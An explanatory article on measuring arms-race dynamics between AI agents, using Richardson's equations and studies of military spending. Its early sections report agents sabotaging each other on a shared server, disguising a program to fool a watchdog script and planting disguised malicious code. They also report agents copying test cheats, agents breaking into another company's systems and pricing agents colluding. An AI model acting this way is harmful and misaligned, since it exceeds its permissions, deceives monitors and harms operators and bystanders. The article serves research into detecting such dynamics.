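# Detecting and measuring arms-race dynamics between AI agents

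## What counts as an arms race between AI agents

An arms race between AI agents is a process in which each agent builds up or escalates at least partly because the other does. Suppose two agents work on the same server, and one's owner wants the site's main program written in Rust while the other's owner wants TypeScript. The Rust agent replaces the existing program with its own. The TypeScript agent restores its version and adds a script that kills the Rust program whenever it starts. The Rust agent then gives its program a false name and, when the script still finds it, locks the other agent out of the server. Neither owner asked for this sabotage, which came about because each agent responded to the other's last move with a stronger one.

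Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that unfolded similarly. Three copies of one of the company's Claude AI models were each told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents disabled one another's accounts, set scripts to hunt down competing processes and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. In some runs one agent won by force, while in others the agents worked out a truce, apologised and asked a human to step in.

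### The causal claim

*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) treats military arms races as enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers, which prompt both to compete in acquiring military capability. Much of this does not carry over to AI agents. The agents in Anthropic's experiment were in conflict only because their orders were incompatible, and their rivalry lasted four hours. The causal part does carry over, so in an arms race between two agents, each would have escalated less if the other had escalated less.

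An action–reaction process is an interaction in which each side's move depends on what the other has done, and an arms race is one that escalates. Both sides must be reacting. If a spam filter tightens whenever a spammer sends more mail, but the spammer would have sent more anyway, there is no race. Two negotiating agents that answer each concession with a concession are both reacting, but they are heading towards a deal rather than escalating. An arms race may level off after a while and still count as one.

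### How agents see each other's moves

The agents here are mostly language-model agents, programs in which a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text) chooses actions over many steps, often with tools such as a command line. Such an agent's information about a rival comes only from its input, which is usually text. In the war game in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), each agent's prompt included a history of the other nations' actions, except their private messages to third parties, and a summary of the consequences. Sellers in one of Anthropic's pricing experiments could read a public board of listings. On a shared machine, an agent can gather this information itself by listing the running processes or reading the log of changes to the code.

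An agent can react only to what it reads, so the channel between two agents is the natural place to look for a reaction. Experimenters can also easily change what an agent reads there while holding everything else fixed. Nobody could have done the same in 1910 by showing the British Admiralty a false German naval budget, because the rest of Europe could not be held fixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents a shared file of their teammates' earlier work, including code that cheated on a test. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat cut the share of agents that copied it from 96% to 68%. The models' weights (the numbers fixed in training) were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the text.

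### Four patterns that resemble a race

Two sides' arms levels can rise together without either driving the other. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, thought that states normally arm for reasons internal to their own armaments policy, and that the action–reaction account is "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". Nils Petter Gleditsch's survey of explanations for arms purchases, also in Smith, lists domestic interest groups, authoritarian rule and long economic upswings alongside reaction to a rival. An AI agent's internal reasons to arm come from its instructions and training. If its operator tells it to maximise military strength, or its training has taught it to equate strength with safety, it will build up even if its rival does nothing. The way to detect this is to pair the agent with a passive rival and see whether it still builds up.

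A common cause is harder to rule out, because AI agents are often copies of one another. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment and asked them to build a game, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They made the same choice because they were the same model in the same situation, not because they were responding to one another. If they had all chosen to double a bid instead, a chart of the bids would have looked like a bidding war. Shared information can also make different agents act alike. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that trading agents may all sell at once because they follow highly correlated signals with similar strategies.

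In live incidents it can be very hard to tell whether agents influenced each other or acted alike because of a common cause. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents left each other messages, and one of them reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing so. This suggests influence, but Anderson also notes that an agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. In that case, its peers' behavior may have been more an excuse than a cause.

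Agents that influence one another may only be copying. Vaid's agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. An experiment that tests only whether A changes when B's behaviour changes would give a positive result here, even though the agents were not rivals. Cheating did not harm the teammates who had cheated before, and agents had no reason to outdo them. An agent playing a nation can copy and race at once, by answering a rival's new missile with the same missile. One check is to show the agent the same purchase by a country that poses no threat to it. If it still buys the missile, the purchase is weak evidence of rivalry.

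Collusion is the opposite problem, too little competition where there should be some. Hammond and colleagues describe it roughly as secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. They contrast it with conflict, which they define as any outcome that some agent could improve on without making another worse off, in a setting where the agents' interests partly overlap. In pricing, the two can look very similar from outside. Anthropic put three to eight profit-seeking agents into a Bertrand game, a standard model in which sellers compete on price. With a private channel, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Each price depended on the others, as in a price war, but no agent undercut another. A monitor that checks only for escalation would classify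 this market as healthy.

The same agents can collude with competitors and also act aggressively toward them. According to Anderson, after Anthropic introduced training meant to make Claude resist adversarial agents, Claude formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a business simulation in which agents compete.

### Why both sides arm, and how the levels move

Two bodies of theory describe arms races, and they explain different things. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game, each side chooses once whether to arm. Arming is the better choice whatever the rival does, because it gives an advantage over an unarmed rival and protection against an armed one. The game explains why sensible players both arm even though both end up worse off than if neither had. But neither player reacts to the other, since each chooses without seeing the other's choice and would arm whatever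 it was. Two agents that both arm may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma without being in an arms race in the causal sense.

The other approach comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who began putting the causes of war into equations during the First World War. His model describes how each side's level of arms changes over time and leaves out why anyone would want to arm. Each side arms faster the more its rival has and more slowly the more it already has itself, and standing grievances add a constant amount to the rate. Depending on which of these effects is stronger, the two levels settle or climb without limit. This model is the more useful starting point for measurement because an observer can record levels over time. Smith finds that it has prompted far more empirical work than game theory, where researchers tend to illustrate the mathematics with historical examples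 instead of testing it.

AI agents, unlike people, often face copies of themselves, which raises the question of whether they should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Some decision theorists, whose work Hammond and colleagues review, argue that they should, because a copy will very likely make the same choice. When Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which ruined their scores.

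### Symmetric and asymmetric races, fast and slow

An arms race is symmetric when both sides build the same thing, such as warships, and asymmetric when they build different things, such as castles and siege engines. Two agents bidding against each other are in a symmetric race. An agent that breaks into networks and an agent that defends them are in an asymmetric race, and an observer cannot directly compare their capability levels because there is no common unit.

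Biologists have studied the asymmetric case the longest. Dawkins and Krebs's 1979 paper *Arms races between and within species* describes how an adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, changes the selection pressure on another, such as its prey, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this continues in both directions, runaway escalation may follow. One of their examples is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The hosts have become very good at spotting cuckoo eggs but are still very bad at spotting cuckoo nestlings, so a race can be intense at one point of contact and absent at the next. Dawkins and Krebs also listed ways a race can end: one lineage drives the other extinct, one reaches its optimum and so keeps the other from reaching its own, both settle at a local optimum, or the two cycle indefinitely.

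Their best-known idea about who gets ahead is the life–dinner principle. The rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner, so selection should act more strongly on the rabbit. The biology gives limited support for expecting the agent with more at stake to react harder. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, modelled the principle mathematically and found that other asymmetries easily override it. Prey usually outnumber predators, so any one rabbit rarely meets a fox, and this can make selection weaker on rabbits than on foxes despite the higher stakes. McLean and colleagues also measure the share of attacks that succeed, which suits asymmetric races generally. In their model, a share of one half means that neither side is ahead.

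Dawkins and Krebs also separated two time scales, a distinction that matters a good deal for AI. A fox chasing a rabbit is in a race that lasts a minute, while the fox and rabbit lineages are in one that lasts for ages. In their military parallel, the short race is one submarine hunting one ship, and the long race is designers learning from each sinking to build better submarines and better ships.

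For language-model agents, the fast race takes place within an encounter, as each agent reacts to what it reads while its weights stay fixed. The slow race takes place between encounters, when developers retrain a model, users rewrite its instructions or a learning system updates itself on the results. Hammond and colleagues describe the slow race as co-adaptation, in which agents exploit each other's weaknesses and so force each other to acquire new capabilities. Developers have used this process deliberately to train AlphaGo, which became superhuman at Go partly by playing against itself.

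How much carries over from one encounter to the next depends on what the agent keeps. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. These experiments measured copying rather than racing, but the same caution applies to escalation. An agent that turns aggressive in one session may start the next one calm, so a test within a single session cannot measure a slow race across sessions.

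### What it takes to show a race

Probably the best-known claim that AI agents fall into arms races comes from Hammond and colleagues, who describe the "rapid emergence of arms race dynamics" among simulated nations run by AI agents, even from neutral starting conditions. They base this claim on a war game by Rivera and colleagues, whose main evidence is that the simulated nations' military capacity rose steadily, whichever model played them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced Hammond and colleagues' work in February 2025, said that most of the dynamics covered in their report had not yet emerged outside the laboratory.

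An arms race would produce a steady rise, but so would internal motives, and the designers had given some of the nations the aim of changing the world order. A common cause would also produce one, and every nation in a given run used the same model. Smith describes the same difficulty in the military literature, where economists call it an identification problem. Exponential growth in two countries' arms may come from mutual reaction, from a military-industrial complex in each country, or from a third country that both fear. More data of the same kind does not help, because all three causes would produce the same curve.

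A useful test for reaction is whether A's next step is bigger after B escalates than after B holds still, with the model, the instructions and the outside news unchanged, and whether the same is true of B's response to A. Without that comparison, the content of the moves can be evidence of reaction. In Anthropic's server experiment, one agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's watchdog script would leave it alone. That plan makes sense only as a response to the watchdog, so it is better evidence of reaction than any upward trend. Measuring how much of the escalation came from reaction would still call for runs in which the rivals sat idle.

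Anyone responsible for a system of interacting agents therefore has four questions to answer, and the order matters:

1. What to measure. This means deciding who the parties are (sessions, or successive versions of a model), which of their actions count as escalation, and over what time scale.
2. Whether there is reaction, in both directions, once internal motives and common causes are out of the way.
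3. Whether the reaction runs away or settles. Two agents can react to each other indefinitely at a level that does no harm.
4. How to damp it. The remedy depends on the answer to the second question. Slowing the exchange between two agents may calm a true race, but it will do nothing about two copies of a model whose instructions would have made them escalate in separate rooms.

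## Richardson's equations and when a race runs away

Richardson's model is a pair of equations for how fast two sides' arms levels change. Call the sides A and B, and let x be A's level and y be B's. The levels could be warships, dollars or points on a scale of severity, and time could run in years or seconds. The equations are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which A's level is rising at a given moment. It has three parts:

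- **ky** is A's reaction to B. The reaction coefficient k is the speed of build-up that each unit of B's arms adds. If k is 0.3 and B has 10 units, this term adds 3 units to A's level per unit of time.
- **−ax** is the restraint that comes from A's own level. Richardson had in mind the expense and weariness of keeping up large forces, so a is the fatigue coefficient.
- **g** is the grievance term, a constant push that is there even if B has nothing. It can be negative, in which case A is content and tends to disarm.

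The corresponding parameters for B are l, b and h. The grievance terms, g and h, explain why disarmament may not last. If both sides scrapped everything while g and h stayed positive, they would immediately start rearming at those rates.

### When the race settles

The levels stop changing when both rates are zero. Setting dx/dt to zero gives x = (ky + g)/a, which is where A would stop if B stayed at y. Setting dy/dt to zero gives y = (lx + h)/b. Both are straight lines on a chart of x against y, and the two sides can rest only where the lines cross:

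x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

To see whether they will get there, follow one extra unit of arms around the loop. If B gains a unit and keeps it, A ends up k/a higher. B then rises by l/b for each unit A has added, so the original unit comes back to B as kl/(ab) units. If ab exceeds kl, each echo is smaller than the last and the race settles. If kl exceeds ab, each echo is larger and the race runs away. The standard algebra for such equations gives the long-run growth rate:

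r = ½[√((a − b)² + 4kl) − (a + b)]

This is negative when ab is larger than kl and positive when kl is larger.

With a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 1, each side would stop at g/a = 2 if neither reacted to the other. Successive rounds of reaction add 1.2, then 0.72 and so on, so both sides settle at 5. The growth rate is −0.2, so the remaining distance to 5 halves about every 3.5 time units. Mutual reaction accounts for 3 of the 5 units, which makes this an arms race in the causal sense even though it levels off.

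If k and l rise to 0.6 and the other values stay the same, the lines cross at −10, which is an impossible level of arms, and the growth rate is 0.1. Starting from zero, each side has 10 units after about 7 time units, 30 after 14 and 70 after 21. Once the grievances are negligible compared with the levels of arms, those levels double about every 7 time units. In the borderline case, where ab equals kl, the lines are parallel, and positive grievances make the levels rise linearly without limit.

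"Runaway" here describes only the levels of arms. The equations don't model the decision to attack, and Smith points out that exponential growth could end in bankruptcy as well as in war.

The grievances, g and h, do not appear in the stability condition. They affect where a stable race settles, and the outcome of an unstable race can depend on both the grievances and the starting point. With k = l = 0.6 and g = h = −1, both sides are content. They will disarm completely if each starts below 10 units and race without limit if each starts above 10. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions, g or h, is really defensiveness, k or l.

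Only the product of the two reactions matters for stability, so an agent that reacts weakly can offset one that reacts strongly. With k = 0.9 and l = 0.1 the product is still 0.09, and the race settles, though at 8.75 for A and 3.75 for B. If l is zero, no value of k can cause a runaway. Measuring A's level in different units changes k and l in opposite directions but leaves kl unchanged, so the stability condition can be applied to asymmetric races without a common unit of strength.

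The outcome also depends on what an agent reacts to. Richardson considered sides that respond to the gap between them, with K(y − x) in place of ky. This adds K to the fatigue coefficient as well as to the reaction, so the race always settles. Since arms races do occur, he concluded that this kind of rivalry could not adequately describe them. But the result depends on both sides being satisfied with parity. If each wants one and a half times what the other has, the gap term becomes K(1.5y − x), and the race runs away unless fatigue from other sources is at least half of K. Telling an agent to keep up with a rival is therefore much safer than telling it to stay ahead.

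Agents may also respond to a rival's latest increase instead of its level. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017) analysed this version in *A critique of the Richardson equations* and found that both sides return to normal levels as long as each answers an escalation with a smaller one, however slowly they calm down on their own. They consider this condition more plausible than Richardson's original one, and the model may suit agents that see only the last move.

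### Why numbers matter

Adding agents can turn a stable race into a runaway without making any of them more aggressive. Suppose n identical agents each react to every other one with coefficient k. When all are at the same level x, each faces (n − 1)x units of rival arms, so the long-run growth rate is (n − 1)k − a. *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson's Model* (Martins, 2021) derives this for countries and shows that differences between them fade at the rate a + k, so identical agents end up escalating together.

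With a = 0.5 and k = 0.3, two agents have a growth rate of −0.2 and settle at 5, as before. Three have a growth rate of +0.1. Every pair among them would be stable if left alone, but the three together run away, doubling about every 7 time units. With four agents the rate is 0.4 and the levels double in less than 2. Martins concludes that no such system can stay stable for an arbitrary number of actors. (Beckmann and colleagues say that three identical parties are stable whenever fatigue exceeds reaction, but this is a mistake, since it must exceed twice the reaction. Their own example of a stable trio, with fatigue of 0.1 and reaction of 0.05, is exactly on the boundary.)

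Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Smith gives this as a historical example of a reaction function. One country can follow such a rule, but if three did, each would aim to match the other two combined, and no positive fleet sizes would satisfy them all.

All this assumes that an agent's reactions to its rivals add up. If it reacts to the average of its rivals instead of their total, the growth rate stays at k − a however many rivals there are. It is not obvious which a language-model agent would do, but an experimenter could find out by changing the number of rivals it reads about while keeping each rival's level the same.

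Whether a race runs away also depends on who reacts to whom. Richardson represented an alliance by setting the reaction coefficients between allies to zero. If two of the three agents above become allies and the third still faces both, the growth rate falls from 0.1 to about −0.08, and the race settles with the allies at about 11 units each and the outsider at about 16. *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race* (Hunter, 1980) likewise found that a race grows without limit when each nation arms against both others, but not when there are only two sides.

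Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, proved more generally that, for any number of nations, reducing the reactions between allies can never destabilise a stable race, though he noted that this may fail if outsiders react more strongly to the new alliance. He also proved that a race can be stable only if every participant has some fatigue. This second result is worrying for software, because an agent has a fatigue coefficient of zero if it loses nothing by escalating and no instruction or training restrains it.

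A third party can also keep a race between two others from running away. Beckmann and colleagues gave an example in which two sides with fatigue of 0.05 and reaction of 0.1 would have a runaway race on their own. They added a peacekeeper that becomes more involved as the two sides arm and lowers both their levels in proportion. With its coefficients also at 0.1, the levels cycle without growing or dying out.

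### Counting in turns

Software agents usually act in turns, so it is easier to count rounds than to use continuous time. If both agents move at once in each round, A's equation becomes

x(t+1) = (1 − a)x(t) + ky(t) + g

and B's changes in the same way. A share 1 − a of last round's level carries over, and the reaction and grievance add to it.

Leaving grievances aside, each round multiplies the pair of levels (x, y) by a matrix, a square table of numbers, with rows (1 − a, k) and (l, 1 − b). This changes the ratio between x and y for most pairs. A few mixtures keep their ratio, and each round multiplies them by a fixed number called an eigenvalue. The growth factor is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, because its mixture eventually outweighs the others. As long as a and b are no greater than 1, the growth factor is 1 + r, where r is the growth rate from before. The race runs away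 if the growth factor is above 1.

For two identical agents, the eigenvalues are 1 − a + k and 1 − a − k. The first applies when both agents are equally far above or below their resting level, and the second when one is as far above it as the other is below. With a = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2 when k = 0.3, and 1.1 and −0.1 when k = 0.6. The table gives results for agents that start from zero with a = 0.5 and g = 1.

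| Agents | k | Growth rate | Growth factor | Each agent's level after 10 rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 4.5 | Settles at 5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 15.9 | Runs away |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 15.9 | Runs away |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 69.8 | Runs away |

In the first few rounds, a race that will settle looks a lot like one that won't. The levels in the first row begin 1, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0, and those in the second begin 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6. But each increase is 0.8 times the one before in the first row, and 1.1 times in the second. Real data would be noisier, but the example shows why a rising level is weak evidence of a runaway.

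Agents may also alternate, so that B sees A's new move before making its own. The boundary stays at ab = kl, but the growth factor moves further from 1 in both shrinking and growing races, because B responds to newer information. In the two-agent examples, the factor of 0.8 falls to about 0.76 and the factor of 1.1 rises to about 1.14.

Discrete turns can also cause an instability that Richardson's original equations do not have. If a is above 1, an agent cuts back by more than its whole level in one round. With a = b = 1.8 and k = l = 0.3, one eigenvalue is −1.1. Any gap between the agents then changes sign and grows by a tenth every round, even though ab is far larger than kl.

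### Delay

Slow reactions can cause similar swings. In 1978 W. W. Hill published a version of Richardson's equations in which each side's rate of change depends on both levels as they were some time earlier. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, worked out the exact lag at which a race that would otherwise settle no longer does. For two identical sides, their formula reduces to π/(2(a + k)), which is about 1.96 time units in the stable example. They also found that Hill's threshold, which would be nearly 6 in this example, was three times too high.

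Beyond the limit, each side is correcting for a situation that has already passed, so it overshoots. If the sides are identical, the gap between them becomes unstable first, with one side's arsenal large while the other's is small. What happens next depends on how hostility changes as arsenals grow. In Faria and Martynyuk's interpretation, if hostility weakens, the two sides will probably settle into a steady cycle of build-up and relaxation. If it accelerates, no stable cycle forms, and a small disturbance can set off an explosive escalation.

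This may not fully apply to AI agents, because in Hill's version each side is late to notice its own level as well as its rival's.

Most software agents can check their own level immediately but learn the rival's level late. If the lag applies only to the rival's level, a stable race stays stable however long the lag is, because an increase by one agent still leads, through the rival's response, to a smaller further increase of its own, only later. A runaway race still runs away, but more slowly. In the example with k = 0.6, learning the rival's level 5 time units late increases the doubling time from 7 time units to about 26. Hill's version fits better when an agent sees the effects of its own moves late, for instance if it keeps launching new jobs before the earlier ones appear in its count.

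### Ceilings and increasing returns

Any real runaway race eventually reaches a limit and levels off. Beckmann and colleagues give the example of two news outlets competing over a scandal, neither of which can devote more than all its coverage to it. If each agent in the k = 0.6 example has a budget that caps it at 50 units, both reach the cap after about 18 time units and stay there. On a chart, this could look like a race that has settled. Raising the cap to 100 would distinguish the two cases, because agents in the runaway would climb to the new limit, while agents that had settled at 5 would stay there.

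Reactions can also level off. In another version by Beckmann and colleagues, a side is more likely to escalate in each of many small encounters when its rival's level is higher. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the reaction has a maximum, and the levels always have a stable resting point.

A race can do harm even when spending has a ceiling. *Nonlinear economic growth dynamics in the context of a military arms race* (Metz and Viorel, 2020) combines a Richardson-type model with a standard model of economic growth and limits the share of capital that each country can lose to military spending. All levels stayed bounded. In one run, with productivities of 0.18 and 0.15, the stronger country's economy ended up about 2.2 times as large as the weaker country's. With no military spending, the same equations give a ratio of about 1.3.

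Increasing returns, where each further unit of strength costs less to produce than the last, have the opposite effect to a ceiling. Brito and Intriligator (1999), in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, argued that weapons production was moving toward increasing returns as weapons came to depend on computers and software. An arms race can then have several stable equilibria, and an arms control agreement could benefit both sides by moving them to a lower one. They thought this was a big enough change that a new model should replace Richardson's.

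A small change to the stable example shows how two equilibria can arise. Suppose the fatigue coefficient drops from 0.5 to 0.2 once a side's level passes 20, because expansion gets easier at scale, and a budget caps each side at 100. Two agents resting at 5 will return there if something pushes them both up to 15, but if it pushes them both to 25, they will climb to 100 and stay. A tester who only nudged them around 5 would measure a growth factor of 0.8 and see no sign that a larger push could start a runaway race. Software seems especially prone to this, since writing the first attack script takes work and running a thousand copies takes little.

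### Do the agents stop to think?

Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Economists wanted to know whether people who did stop to think would behave the same way. In *Some simple models of arms races* (1964), Intriligator restated the model as two curves, each showing one side's best stock of weapons given the other's. As Smith explains, Intriligator then derived Richardson-type equations from the best strategies for fighting a nuclear war in *Strategic considerations in the Richardson model of arms races* (1975).

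*Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) shows how such a derivation works. In the model, each government divides its national product between consumption and weapons, and wants as much consumption and security as it can get over time. Weapons need upkeep in proportion to the stock, which gives fatigue a concrete meaning. Military planners determine how much security a given stock provides by working out the best way to fight a missile war with it. Brito and Intriligator assumed that each extra weapon eventually adds less security than the one before, and showed that there are levels at which neither government wants to change its stock.

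Whether the governments reach those levels depends on how far ahead they look. If each takes the other's current stock as given, the process settles, as in a stable Richardson race. If they use the other's rate of build-up to predict its future stock, the process may not settle. In the turn-based example, suppose each agent has k = 0.3 and reacts to the level its rival would reach in three rounds if its latest change continued. Any gap between the two then reverses every round and eventually grows by more than a third each time.

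The right reading depends on the kind of software agent. A script that restarts a program whenever a rival stops it is exactly the case Richardson described, and its reaction can be read from the code. Language-model agents often reason at length before acting, and equations with fixed positive coefficients cannot describe a runaway race that ends in a truce like those in Anthropic's server experiment. For these agents, k is best treated as a summary of behaviour under particular instructions and with a particular history, and it may change if either changes.

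The two readings also predict different behavior. If an agent is calculating, telling it that its rival will match every increase should change its response, because escalation now gains it less. If its response stays the same, Richardson's description is probably good enough.

### What the fatigue coefficient means

The coefficients a and b are harder to interpret than k and l. Smith lists three possibilities: fatigue, as Richardson intended; the speed at which a side adjusts towards the level it wants; and bureaucratic inertia. The equation looks the same in each case, so researchers who estimated it from military budgets found it hard to judge whether their results were sensible. *Arms Races* (Raine, Burghes and Borrie, 2008) suggests that the restraint works over the lifetime of a national parliament. For a five-year parliament, the value of a would be about 0.2 per year.

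How a is interpreted matters when someone tries to change it. In the stable example, both sides settle at 5 with a and b at 0.5. If a and b measure fatigue, doubling them to 1 changes nothing else, and the levels fall to about 1.4. Beckmann and colleagues treat a as the speed at which a side returns to a fixed normal level, which is 2 in this example. Doubling that speed also doubles the grievance term, so the levels fall only to about 2.9. If a is the speed at which a side moves towards a target that depends on the rival, doubling it doubles both k and the grievance term, and the sides settle at 5 again, only faster.

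Inertia is easiest to see in the turn-based equation, where 1 − a is the share of last round's level that carries over, so a large a means little inertia. A language-model agent may carry over some of its level because its input includes a record of its own earlier moves.

With AI agents, an experimenter can try to separate these meanings by changing one thing at a time. Charging the agent more for each escalation should increase fatigue, and allowing it more actions per turn should increase its speed of adjustment. Removing the agent's own past moves from its input, but keeping the rival's, should reduce inertia.

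## What tests on military spending found

Researchers had to estimate Richardson's coefficients from historical records, usually of annual military spending. They found few pairs of rivals whose spending followed his equations, and the best-documented relation stopped holding in the late 1990s. Anyone with only a log of two AI agents' actions will face many of the same difficulties.

### Richardson's own test

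Richardson tested his model on the Entente and the Central Powers, the two alliances that fought the First World War. He added up each alliance's military spending for 1908 to 1914 and found exponential growth. According to Smith, Richardson took this as support for the model, because spending grows exponentially in a runaway arms race.

Growth like this does not require a rival, however. Suppose the two sides have the same coefficients and the same level of arms, x. Each side's equation then becomes

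dx/dt = (k − a)x + g

The path of x depends on k − a, so it cannot be used to estimate k and a separately. If k is 0.6 and a is 0.5, arms eventually grow at a rate of 0.1. They follow the same path if k is 0 and a is −0.1, which could describe two countries that ignore each other while their arms industries successfully lobby for bigger budgets every year.

To separate these explanations, a researcher needs an event that directly changes one side's arms but not the other's, and can then check whether the other side follows. Richardson's totals were badly suited to this because he combined allies' figures, partly to smooth the statistics, and this removed the irregularities that the test needs.

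### Rivals tested in pairs

Later researchers tested whether one country's past military spending helped predict another's, after accounting for the second country's own past spending. In *Arms Race Modeling*, Majeski and Jones (1981) ran this test on twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races. In most pairs, the two countries' spending was independent. In the rest, the data did not support Richardson's form of the equations. The data covered 1949 to 1975, and 27 annual figures can reveal only a fairly strong reaction, so some pairs that appeared independent may have been reacting weakly.

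Greece and Turkey were one of the exceptions. Majeski and Jones found that the two countries' spending moved together within the same year. Annual figures cannot show which country changed its spending first, and a common cause would produce the same pattern. For example, both countries belong to NATO, and a change in the alliance's demands could have affected both budgets at once.

Researchers have studied Greece and Turkey many times. Kollias and Makrydakis (1997) found systematic competition in armaments, but only when they allowed for a change in defence policy partway through the period. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found some form of cointegration, meaning that the two countries' spending kept to a shared long-run path, but the relation was not of Richardson's type. A shared path can arise without a race, for instance if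 one country does all the adjusting or if both follow a third.

Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, replaced Richardson's equations with a repeated game. Greece and Turkey each devote either a high or a low share of income to the military, which gives four possible states: both high, both low, only Greece high, or only Turkey high. A Markov-switching model estimates how likely the pair is to move from one state to another. If Turkey is more likely to switch to high spending when Greece's spending is already high, that is evidence that Turkey is reacting to Greece. Unlike a fixed reaction coefficient, the model can represent sudden changes of policy.

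*Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) counts this test among numerous attempts that produced no clear evidence of a Greek–Turkish arms race. In a longer run of annual data, from 1960 to 2020, a shock to one country's military spending also had no significant effect on the other's.

India and Pakistan provide the strongest evidence for Richardson's model. Smith reports that their military spending, in constant dollars, showed a fairly stable action–reaction relation from 1962 to 1997. The relation seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. One possible explanation is that matching a rival's conventional forces matters less once both sides have nuclear weapons, but the timing alone cannot establish this.

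Even the earlier relation depends on the model. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith note that the apparent race disappeared in Oren's alternative 1994 model, which was based on the level of hostility between the two countries. Hostility could be a common cause, since a crisis over Kashmir would give both governments a reason to spend more. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) raises another complication. Asymmetric cointegration means, roughly, that increases and decreases are linked in different ways, whereas Richardson's equations use the same coefficients for both.

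### Counting weapons instead of money

Budgets are a poor guide to military strength when a country receives weapons as gifts or in exchange for political loyalty. Rattinger (1976), in *From War to War to War*, therefore counted the tanks, combat aircraft and warships that Israel, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Syria held each year from 1957 to 1973, and added troop numbers from 1967. He also gave the weapons a capability score by multiplying their speed, combat radius and payload, so that replacing old weapons with better ones would count as a build-up.

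Rattinger treated the years before and after the 1967 war as separate races and fitted two kinds of equation. In one, as in Richardson's model, a country reacts to its rival's level, and in the other it reacts when the rival's latest increase exceeds what the country is willing to accept. He tried three time lags for each kind and estimated 432 equations for the first race and 648 for the second.

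Many apparent reactions vanished after correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's error to resemble the next year's, which can make chance patterns look significant. Some of the pre-1967 reactions that remained were mutual, such as those between the Israeli and Syrian navies, which each responded to the other's strength. Others were one-way. Each extra Egyptian aircraft was associated with 0.43 more Israeli aircraft a year later, but Egypt's air force did not respond to Israel's.

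After 1967, Israel was almost the only country still reacting to its rivals' arms. It had about 0.24 more tanks for each extra Arab tank the year before, while no Arab country adjusted its tank force in response to Israel's. The only mutual race left was between Israel and Syria, in missile boats.

These results rest on very little data. For each equation he reported, Rattinger estimated three or four numbers from between four and nine observations. One equation, based on four observations, relates the size of Israel's army to that of Iraq's three years earlier, with a coefficient of 2.2 and an almost perfect fit. In his figures, Iraq's army stayed at 70,000 until it rose to 85,000 in 1970, and Israel's stayed at about 61,500 until it rose to 94,500 in 1973. The equation essentially reflects only these two increases, the second of which was 2.2 times the first.

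The large number of equations also raises the risk of false positives. If no country had reacted to any other, about 54 of the 1,080 equations would still show a significant reaction at the usual 5% threshold. Rattinger defended his approach by noting that he fitted no more than three equations, identical except for the lag, to any one subset of the data. He also required each equation as a whole to be significant, which would remove some false positives. These precautions make any single finding more credible, but some of the reactions in his final list could easily be accidents, as he acknowledged.

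Rattinger's estimates also showed the fatigue that Richardson would expect in Israel, where existing weapons generally held back further growth, but mostly not in the Arab countries. In one equation, each tank Jordan already had was associated with 2.12 tanks the following year, which implies a fatigue coefficient of −1.12. Rattinger suggested that something other than cost was limiting Arab purchases, and foreign suppliers' willingness to sell is an obvious candidate. If so, the term that Richardson meant to represent a country's own weariness reflected decisions by the Soviet or American government.

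### Pooling many countries

If each pair of rivals has too few years of data, researchers can combine data from many countries. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith did this with 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. They tested whether factors including a country's income, population, wars, level of democracy and rivals' total military spending predicted its military burden, the share of its GDP spent on the military. For most countries outside the NATO and Warsaw Pact alliances, they also added up the military spending of each country's "security web", meaning its neighbours and any other powers that affect its security, friendly or not.

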